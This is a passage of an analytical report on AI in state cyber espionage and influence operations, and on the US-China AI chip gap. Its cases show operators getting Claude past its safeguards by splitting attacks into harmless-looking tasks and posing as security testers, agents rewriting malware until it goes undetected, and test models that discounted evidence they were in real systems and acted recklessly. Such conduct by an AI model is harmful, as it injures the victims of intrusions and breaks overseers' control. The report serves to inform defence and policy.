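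The group had written software that split each attack into small technical jobs and handed them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked harmless by itself, and the operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing a client's defences. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and giving permission.

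Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. If people did only the remaining 10 to 20 per cent, the same staff could run five to ten times as many attacks. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, similarly estimated in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people.

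Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, which slowed the operators because they had to check its findings. Most of the tools were open-source programs that security testers use every day. AI gave the group more labour and speed, but it doesn't seem to have given them any new way of breaking in.

Outside experts disagreed about how much the case proved. Klein himself told CyberScoop that people had built the software around Claude and that this was the hardest part. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, and University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* both criticized Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let others look for the same intruder. Klein replied that Anthropic shares such traces privately with other companies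 and research labs. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, welcomed the disclosure but pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary software could have done as well.

The attribution to China relies on similarities to earlier Chinese operations, targets that would interest the Ministry of State Security, and other evidence, which Klein would not disclose. The operators also worked office hours, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use an American model whose owner was likely to catch them, and suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the job than any Chinese model they had. Later cases favour this explanation, because other foreign hackers kept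 using Claude after Anthropic had shown that it was watching.

### Espionage in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In the most serious state-backed case, a Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic's evidence fits public reports that link the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service.

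The Russians copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. They also stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it was built. They took over companies that run hotel Wi-Fi so they could send malicious software to guests, and were particularly interested in Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers.

Their AI agents repeatedly tested whether security products could detect the group's malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware and retested it until it went undetected. Defenders have long relied on new detection rules to make attackers start over, but starting over takes little effort when it is automated. Anthropic concludes that, at least in theory, a capable attacker could now get past detection rules faster than defenders can write them.

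A Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates. They had Claude search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment, and one of these searches produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The group collected information that would interest Chinese intelligence, but its hands-on intrusions concentrated on victims inside China, so its purpose is hard to judge.

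Small groups and individuals used the same methods. One French-speaking activist targeted 42 European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and suppliers, and broke into at least 14 of them. The activist used stolen access keys to pay for the AI. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable. In a separate study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026.

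These cases suggest that others can also benefit from America's lead in AI. The Russian and Chinese-speaking operators didn't need to build a frontier model because they could use an American one. A lead gives America exclusive use of a model only if the developer withholds it or can stop foreign spies from using it. Some evidence suggests that developers can do this. Anthropic found no hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which have stricter safeguards, and a Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed.

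### American operations

There is much less public evidence of American use. AI companies' threat reports cover customers they have banned, and the companies want to keep American agencies as customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used Claude, through the software company Palantir, in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. The newspaper did not establish what Claude did. Trump hinted afterwards that American technical skill had turned off the lights in the city. If so, hacking helped the aircraft and soldiers reach Maduro but could not have replaced them.

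### Has hacking decided a conflict?

Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is the best-known case of sabotage by software. Its target was the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. The plant had no connection to the internet, so the program probably arrived on portable drives. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing operators normal readings, and destroyed roughly 1,000 of about 9,000. Iran replaced them and continued to enrich uranium, so the sabotage caused at most a delay. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

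Ukraine is a harder test because Russia had years to prepare. Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours in December 2015. On the morning of the full-scale invasion in February 2022, they disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. In December 2023 they shut down Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, and left some 24 million customers without service, many of them for days. None of these attacks stopped Ukraine from fighting. Technicians restored the networks, foreign companies helped with the defence, and Russia did far more damage to the power grid with missiles and drones.

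Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese group that has broken into American communications, energy, transport and water systems, including some on Guam, where the United States has important bases. In February 2024 American agencies warned that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. Because the systems had little value for espionage, the agencies believed the group was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. China denies involvement. The group has not caused any known disruption, so nobody can say how much it would delay American forces in a war over Taiwan.

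These cases suggest that hacking is very useful for spying, and sometimes useful for supporting an attack, but they give little support to the idea that it could decide a war between great powers. They all come from a time when human labour limited the number of attacks, however, and superintelligence might remove that limit. Whether it mattered would depend on how quickly the victim could repair the damage. As a rough model,

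f = aT / (1 + aT)

where *f* is the share of systems out of action at any time, *a* is the share of working systems that the attacker disables each day and *T* is the number of days a repair takes. If the attacker disables 1 per cent a day and repairs take three days, about 3 per cent of systems are down. If AI makes the attacks ten times as frequent, the share rises to 23 per cent, which could cripple an army. If AI also makes repairs ten times faster, it falls back to 3 per cent. Aschenbrenner's prediction therefore requires AI to help the attacker much more than it helps the people who repair the networks.

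### Why cyberweapons lose their value

An exploit can't be stockpiled as reliably as a missile, because it stops working once someone fixes the flaw it uses, and the attacker may not know that this has happened. Using an exploit also risks revealing it, since defenders can study the attack, repair the software and warn others.

Other governments may copy it too. The US National Security Agency secretly used an exploit called EternalBlue against Windows computers for years. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later. By the end of June, North Korea and Russia had used it in attacks that spread around the world because many organisations had not installed the fix.

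In a 2017 study for RAND, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart found that previously unknown software flaws survived for an average of 6.9 years. In a typical year, someone else discovered and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile. But a large attack may need several exploits for such flaws to work at once. If it needs ten, and each has a 5.7 per cent chance of failing within a year, the chance that all ten still work a year later is 56 per cent. If automated searches raised the yearly failure rate to 30 per cent, that chance would fall to about 3 per cent.

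Exploits are likely to stop working as both sides use AI to search for flaws. A country with a lead in AI might find more exploits than its rival, but it would have to keep replacing them. Its government would also have a reason to use them early in a crisis, before they stopped working.

To disable a particular power station or headquarters at a chosen time, an attacker usually has to be inside its network already, with working passwords and a good knowledge of the equipment. The hackers who shut down Kyivstar had been in its network since at least May 2023, about seven months, which is as long as the entire American lead in AI models. China already has this kind of access to some American infrastructure, and a better American model would not automatically remove it.

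AI may shorten the time needed to prepare a cyberattack. In one criminal case described by Anthropic, an intruder used a developer's stolen key to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Military networks are harder to enter, but if gaining access takes days instead of months, preparing years in advance will become less valuable.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the clearest attempt so far to use a lead in AI to gain an advantage in cyber defence. Through it, Anthropic gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to give them a head start on repairing their software.

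Disclosures of serious flaws rose sharply afterwards, but finding a flaw protects users only once the software's maker has fixed it and they have installed the fix. When the fix becomes public, attackers can compare the old and new versions to discover the flaw, then attack anyone who is slow to update.

Defenders therefore have limited time to act. Chinese open-weight models trail by four to seven months at hacking, which is long enough to update a web browser but perhaps not to replace a water plant's control system. Volt Typhoon routed many of its attacks through old office and home routers whose makers no longer issued fixes, and such routers would still need replacing even if defenders had a better AI model.

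Glasswing also shows that a government can't use the same flaw for both defence and attack. If an American lab finds a flaw in widely used software, Washington can have it repaired, which also protects Chinese users, or keep it secret for an attack, which leaves Americans exposed. Using an AI lead for defence therefore leaves fewer flaws to exploit. This makes the programme better evidence that a lead offers protection than that it offers a decisive advantage. Even the evidence for protection is incomplete, because the number of flaws found doesn't show how many break-ins the repairs prevented.

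### Test models that entered real systems

In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that models undergoing security tests had entered the systems of real companies. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded in September that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

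A government that uses such models for attack could have the same problem with much higher stakes. An agent ordered to disable a military network might follow a connection into the systems of a hospital or a third country. The victim could not easily tell a mistake from a deliberate attack, and might retaliate before anyone explained what had happened.

Older cyberweapons also spread too far. Stuxnet reached about 100,000 computers, most of which had nothing to do with Natanz. But it followed fixed instructions, so its makers could make it harmless on most machines. With an AI agent, the commander has to rely on the agent's judgement about where it is and when to stop.

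### How far influence operations reach

Researchers usually rate influence operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale. A category 1 operation stays within one community on one platform. A category 2 operation covers several platforms without reaching real communities. Higher categories involve real audiences, established media and eventually a response from politicians. The scale measures how far a story spreads but doesn't show whether anyone believed it.

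OpenAI published its first detailed account of such operations in May 2024 and rated none of the five it described above category 2. Later operations have varied much more.

| Operation | Exposed | Category | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked campaign that included false claims about ChatGPT data | 2026 | 1 | One platform, little or no engagement |
| Fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | 2026 | 2 | About 70 websites, little engagement |
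| Russian-linked think tank with copied research | 2026 | 3 (low end) | Several platforms, few views |
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | 2026 | 4 | Daily FM radio and local news outlets |
| Iranian articles under false names | 2026 | 4 | About a dozen real publications |
| Iranian social media comments | 2026 | 2 | Single or double digits of likes, views and replies |
| Russian operation in Latin America | 2026 | 5 | Public responses from politicians |

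The French agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and had more than 250 fake accounts to comment on them, but Anthropic found little sign of a real audience. The operation in the Central African Republic reached many more people because a Russian-backed radio station broadcast its stories every day. Across all its cases, Anthropic found the widest real reach where state media distributed the content.

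Chinese campaigns that used ChatGPT have done poorly. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably came from China. OpenAI placed one campaign in the lowest category.

### The Russian and Iranian campaigns of October 2026

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned the accounts behind two operations, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operation, which OpenAI named Dark Clark, was the first it had placed in category 5. Its main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America.

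The operators ran a think tank called the Social Research Center. They hired local researchers, who interviewed experts and wrote reports without knowing that they worked for Russians. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* quotes OpenAI as calling the think tank the most complex front it had disrupted in two and a half years. Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* notes that the center published more than 60 articles, many of them original research.

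In their most successful effort, the operators posed as education officials in Peru and emailed schools, asking them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed many Poles. At least one event took place. A Polish news outlet reported on it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament proposed barring Bandera's supporters from entry, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

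During the anti-government protests of May 2026 in Bolivia, the operators spread a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company supposedly revealed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny the claim, according to an article titled "OpenAI" in the Bulgarian newspaper *24 Chasa*.

AI played a surprisingly small part in this Russian campaign. The Russians used it to make some of their fake material, but they mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and those reports helped OpenAI catch them. They also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could falsely take credit for, so anyone who judged the campaign by its internal reports would overestimate it.

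The Iranian operation, which OpenAI named Bogus Bylines, invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish articles under their names about the conflict between the United States and Iran. About a dozen publications ran nearly 100 of the articles, including at least 21 in Middle East Monitor, a website based in Britain. The operators' social media comments failed, as CNA also reported.

Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ that AI was more than a shortcut for the Iranians because it helped them write English good enough for real editors, which would have been much harder a few years ago. But this was a gain in language, and models from 2024 could already write fluent English. According to Fakti.bg's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda*, OpenAI thought that both operations resembled sophisticated campaigns from before generative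 AI. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* notes that AI improved the operators' efficiency and fluency more than their methods.

### The GoLaxy documents

The most detailed evidence of Chinese ambitions comes from 399 pages of Chinese documents leaked from GoLaxy, a company founded in 2010 by a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Brett Goldstein, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, received a link to the documents in April 2025, and he and Benson have since put them online in *The GoLaxy Documents*.

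The files describe a "smart propaganda system" that collects millions of items a day from social media, builds profiles of individuals, writes messages for them and manages fake accounts that platforms will find hard to detect. They mention work on Hong Kong and Taiwan. They also contain profiles of 2,000 American public figures and at least 117 Republican members of Congress, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research organisation, has also analysed the files, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026).

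GoLaxy denied the account. Researchers believe the company has worked with senior figures in Chinese intelligence, the Communist Party and the military, but Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that the government directly controls it. The purpose of the American profiles is also uncertain. On the *Scaling Laws* podcast (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025), Goldstein said that GoLaxy was clearly studying Americans, but that it was unclear what it was collecting about them. He added that the older documents describe conventional machine learning. He and Benson inferred the move to generative AI partly from GoLaxy's partnership with DeepSeek. The files are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to build and sell, but much weaker evidence that large numbers of convincing AI personas were already operating in America.

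Taiwan is the best place to look for effects, since China has tried to influence its elections for years. Beijing opposed the Democratic Progressive Party in the January 2024 presidential election, but the party's candidate won. *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024), from the Australian think tank ASPI, judged that Chinese operations probably had little effect on the integrity of the results, and credited Taiwan's civil society and government for this.

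The vote may be too narrow a measure of Beijing's influence, because propaganda that slowly undermines trust could do real harm without changing the result of any one election. Doublethink Lab asked Taiwanese voters before the election whether they believed various stories that Beijing had been spreading, and concluded that China was making significant progress on two of its main aims. But a poll like this can't show where people got their beliefs, since many Taiwanese have their own reasons to distrust their government or the United States.

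### American influence programmes

The United States has run covert campaigns of its own. Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had used at least 300 fake accounts to turn Filipinos against Chinese vaccines during the pandemic. The campaign began in 2020, later spread to Central Asia and the Middle East, and continued until mid-2021. Nobody has measured how many people it persuaded to refuse a vaccine. Reuters also reported that Trump had authorised the CIA in 2019 to run a secret campaign on Chinese social media against the country's leaders.

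In 2022 the research company Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory studied a network of pro-Western accounts that had operated for almost five years. Meta later linked part of it to people associated with the American military. Most posts got no more than a handful of likes or shares, and only 19 per cent of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. American operators seem to have had the same trouble finding an audience as their rivals.

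The Intercept reported in 2024 that American special forces wanted to use AI to create fake internet users with convincing photographs, video and audio, and in 2025 that they were seeking AI agents to expand influence operations abroad. The documents behind these reports don't show whether special forces obtained the tools. The Trump administration moved in 2025 to close most of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster. If established media spread propaganda most widely, those cuts could reduce American influence by more than a better AI model would increase it.

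### Why campaigns achieve less than trials

Unlike the trials, most of the exposed campaigns had almost no audience. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, told LAist in 2024 that AI could produce the content but could not solve the problem of distributing it.

In one of Anthropic's cases, a former editor of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to write about Moldovan politics. One matching post on Telegram had about 2,000 views. If each view came from a different one of Moldova's roughly 2 million adults, and each viewer's opinion moved by 10 points, average opinion in the country would have moved by 0.01 points. A single Telegram post would normally persuade people much less than a nine-minute conversation does.

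However, averages can obscure the people who matter most. The Peruvian school event became important because one member of the European Parliament responded to it, and Bolivia's government had to respond to a single fake recording. An operation aimed at a few officials or editors might therefore succeed without a large audience.

GoLaxy's plans suggest that a government could combine detailed personal records with a persona that talks to its target for months. Neither the trials nor the exposed campaigns have tested this combination, and the models in the trials did not have such records. The approach would still require people to agree to talk to the persona.

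### Undetected operations and interested witnesses

Exposed campaigns are a biased sample of all campaigns. Suppose governments run 100 operations, 90 clumsy and 10 skilful, and investigators catch half of the clumsy ones but only one in 20 of the skilful ones. Investigators would expect to catch 45 clumsy operations and perhaps one skilful one, and might underestimate how common skilful operations are.

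AI companies also see only their own customers, so an operator who runs an open-weight model on private computers leaves no record with OpenAI or Anthropic. Hacking can go unnoticed for years too, as Volt Typhoon did in some networks. Nimmo has warned that influence operations that have failed for years can suddenly succeed if nobody is looking for them.

A hidden influence campaign could have achieved only a limited amount. Its operators can conceal who they are, but a large change in public opinion would show up in polls and elections, and somebody would try to explain it. A small change in a close election could easily pass unnoticed. Hidden access to military networks is more worrying because it might have no visible effect until the day of an attack.

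The companies that publish these cases have their own interests. After Anthropic's 2025 announcement, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an American senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta was a competitor that released open-weight models. Anthropic published its September 2026 cases while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, as WDBO noted. A threat report can advertise the power of a company's models and the vigilance of its staff, but it may also embarrass the company by revealing that criminals and spies have used its product.

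Outsiders have confirmed some of the details. Microsoft described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks two months before Anthropic did, and investigators at All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the tip that led it to the radio operation in the Central African Republic. The Peruvian and Polish news stories and the Iranian articles also exist. But outsiders still can't check how much of the work Claude did in the 2025 campaign or whether the Chinese state was behind it, which are two of the claims about the campaign that matter most to the argument about China.

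## Counting the chips: how large the US compute lead is

The case for American leadership assumes that America holds most of the world's AI chips. Outsiders can check this more easily than they can uncover a hacking campaign, because somebody has to make, ship, pay for and power the chips, and each step leaves traces. All the published counts put America far ahead, although their estimates of China's share range from 5 to 15 per cent.

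Most of these counts come from Epoch AI, which measures compute in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's 8-bit operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

### How outsiders count chips

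Company accounts are the main source for counting chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how researchers estimate the number of chips of each type that designers have sold from earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' estimates. Accounts are less reliable for tracing where the chips go. In the three months to 26 July 2026, customers headquartered in China provided $7.9 billion of Nvidia's revenue, or about 8 per cent, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). The share of its chips that went to China may differ, because Nvidia's immediate customer may be a company that assembles servers for somebody else.

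Customs records help show where chips end up, especially when researchers compare both countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, though trade records can also disagree for reasons other than smuggling.

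Analysts can use satellite images to estimate how many chips a data centre holds. The amount of cooling equipment indicates how much power the chips can use, which suggests how many there are. At Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, analysts judged that one building was operating because the images showed the blur of moving fans on its cooling towers and cars parked in front. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026. This is about 7 per cent of the figure for Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents there. The images don't show which chips are inside, so Epoch also relied on company statements and a report that about 76 per cent of the racks in the area were occupied.

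The main evidence on chip smuggling comes from court cases and investigative journalism, which cover chips that sellers have tried to keep out of the other records.

### Why estimates of China's share differ

The lowest estimate of China's share counts chips by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It left out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rented abroad.

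Epoch's smuggling estimate accounts for much of the difference between this figure and the 10 per cent Epoch published in October. The world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies had legally bought or made about 1.2 million of them. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents raises China's share from 5.5 to about 8.5 per cent. The low and high estimates would put it at about 7 and 13 per cent, respectively.

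The October figure also differs slightly in that it measures where chips have ended up since 2022, whoever owns them. The estimate, based on customs records and production data, is that 72 per cent of AI compute went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

The oldest figure, Segal's 15 per cent for May 2025, is based on the performance of AI clusters, which are large groups of chips connected to work together. It includes only the clusters researchers know about, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats such data as a lower bound for China because the country's computing infrastructure is so opaque. Part of the fall in China's share since May 2025 is probably real, because Epoch found that the share owned by Chinese companies had been shrinking.

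| Estimate | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Chips owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled or rented ones | Just over 5% | Over 70% (five largest owners) |
| The same, plus the median smuggling estimate | Chips owned or smuggled | About 8.5% | Not estimated |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Where chips have ended up since 2022 | About 10% | 72% |
| Segal, May 2025 | Performance of AI clusters | 15% | 75% |

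The October figure is the best guide to the US lead over China because it is recent and counts chips by physical location. It puts US compute at about seven times China's, rather than the five times implied by Segal's figures.

China's share of the world's AI compute may fall further. The compute of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, so older chips soon make up only a small part of the total. A country's share therefore moves towards its share of new chips, and China makes very few.

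### Huawei and Nvidia in 2026

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, against 5.9 million AI chips from Nvidia. The gap in compute is much larger than the gap in the number of chips.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
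| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 times |

A rough calculation puts Huawei's total at about 860,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch's figure. About 1.07 million of its chips are versions of the new Ascend 950, which performs half as many 8-bit operations as an H100. The other 430,000 are older 910Cs, which Epoch compares with the H100 on 16-bit arithmetic and which each count as about three quarters of an H100.

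Huawei's output is thus just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 per cent within Epoch's range of uncertainty. Epoch assumes that Huawei makes about 80 per cent of China's domestic AI compute, so all Chinese designers together would produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, still less than 5 per cent of Nvidia's output. American companies also get chips from other designers, such as Google and AMD, so the comparison with Nvidia alone understates the American lead in new supply.

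### Lithography, memory and packaging

Lithography machines print circuits on silicon. American rules restrict sales of the most advanced machines to China, and Epoch doesn't expect China to produce its own until after 2030. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, therefore fits about 113 million transistors on each square millimetre, while the Taiwanese company TSMC fits 224 million in the same area on the chips it makes for Nvidia.

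Older machines also waste more silicon. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, reported that fewer than half of SMIC's chips worked, compared with 90 per cent of TSMC's at a similar level of technology. The loss is greatest for large chips. If defects fall at random, the share of working chips is roughly

Y = e^(−DA)

where *D* is the number of defects per square millimetre and *A* is the area of the chip. A process that produces 70 per cent working phone chips of 137 square millimetres would produce only 12 per cent working AI chips of 800 square millimetres. This probably explains why Huawei made the main pieces of silicon in the Ascend 950 smaller than those in its predecessor.

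High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit in 2026. It consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep an AI chip busy. Before Washington restricted its sale in December 2024, Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign memory, mostly for Huawei. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year, and CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, is only beginning to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory and 750,000 use a slower kind of memory.

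Packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit. Huawei can partly compensate for its weaker silicon by putting more of it into each package, but a single fault can ruin a larger package and everything in it. China has long experience with packaging, and American rules don't cover much of the equipment it requires, so Huawei's plans depend heavily on this step.

### Could Huawei catch up by 2030?

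Epoch expects the bottleneck to move from memory to the chips themselves. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory in 2026, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory and 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte, or nearly 200 times as much compute in total. By 2028 Nvidia would have only 11 times as much memory but 9 times as much compute per gigabyte, so it would still produce about 100 times as much compute as Huawei, whose output would be about 1 million H100-equivalents.

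Huawei would still trail Nvidia under its own roadmap. Its Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would approach the peak performance of an Nvidia chip from late 2024. Huawei plans to stack layers of processors vertically, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but the first AI chip to use it would arrive in 2030, about two years after Nvidia is due to start stacking denser layers. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, while Nvidia would make about 100 million in 2028.

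Several developments could prove this forecast wrong:

- Huawei could make vertical stacking work sooner or better than expected. China can still buy many of the tools for it, and one leading Dutch supplier, Besi, made 45 per cent of its sales there in late 2025, up from 27 per cent in the first half of the year.
- China could obtain or build better lithography machines, or Washington and its allies could relax their controls.
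- New AI methods could need less memory bandwidth, which would make slower Chinese memory more useful, although Nvidia would benefit too.
- Huawei could make better use of its chips by improving its software and connecting thousands of them in one system. It plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips this year, while Nvidia connects 72 in a rack.

Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

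The forecast for 2028 is fairly convincing because factories take years to build and the estimated gap is so large. The forecast for 2030 is weaker because trends in chip performance can seem to reverse quickly. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman found that the best Chinese chip had narrowed the gap in computing power from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold. Epoch now puts the gap at nearly sevenfold and expects it to reach 17.5-fold next year, though the two comparisons use different chips and number formats.

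### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 rules restricted chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, since training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that stayed just below the communication limit. A year later the US dropped that limit, added one on "performance density" and extended the rules to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as The Straits Times' *How the US will cut off China from more AI chips* explained. The US also blacklisted two Chinese chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads.

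Nvidia then designed the weaker H20, and China imported almost $18 billion worth. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, but Beijing then restricted imports.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 per cent of sales, according to Business Today's *Three affairs, one resignation*. Officials had reportedly relied on estimates that Huawei could make "a few million" of its 910C chips in 2026, a claim the House Select Committee on China (2025) raised in a letter to the Commerce Department. Epoch now expects Huawei to make 430,000.

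The Commerce Department put the policy into effect in January with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would consider each application individually instead of presuming they would refuse it. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Nvidia, AMD and others applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and the government approved 879,868, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. The H200 has the same rated processing power as the H100, and AMD's MI325X has more. The approvals therefore covered at least as much compute as Huawei will make all year.

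Few of these chips seem to have arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that a Commerce official told Congress in July that shipments had begun but were very few. It also reports that Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China.

The Commerce Department tightened policy again with a rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026. Sellers now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that they know will provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. The rule also requires licences for most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinds most of the Biden administration's worldwide rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The department issued the rule within days of Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive.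 Huang resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American officials suspect of diverting chips to China. The board has since reinstated him, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of all the compute in China. At the upper end, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled.

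Epoch estimated the total from both ends of the trade. It first added up alleged diversions outside China and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90 per cent of that figure. In the first, American prosecutors accused people associated with the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, though the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. In the second, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inspections found only about 86,000 at its sites.

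The biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China and investigators detect a quarter of the trade, Epoch's median assumption, the total smuggled would be 600,000. It would be under 190,000 if they detect 80 per cent, and 1.5 million if they detect 10 per cent.

Epoch also estimated the number of illicit dealers inside China and how much each one sold, which gave a median of about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases. The agreement is reassuring, but both estimates rely on some of the same chips and news reports. An analyst at ChinaTalk arrived at 452,000, relying partly on an earlier CNAS estimate that Epoch also used.

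Newer allegations could raise the total number of chips thought to have been smuggled. Business Today reports that a Shanghai company allegedly helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips into China, about half of Epoch's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips. Congress is considering a bill that would require advanced chips to report their location. Nvidia already offers such a feature as an option but has opposed making it compulsory.

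### Chips rented abroad

Neither Epoch's ownership count nor its smuggling estimate includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which was generally legal until November 2026. Nobody has published a reliable total for these rentals, so they are the largest gap in the evidence on Chinese compute. A count by location assigns chips in Malaysia to Malaysia, for example, even if the only customer is in Beijing.

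The new rule applies once Chinese companies use more computing power at a data centre, or across several linked ones, than about 330 advanced Nvidia chips provide, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Data centres that already provide them with more than this have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future chip supplies. Some operators might accept that risk, since their existing chips would keep working. Gavekal Technologies' *Chips* predicts a sharp squeeze on Chinese AI companies but notes that the effect depends heavily on enforcement.

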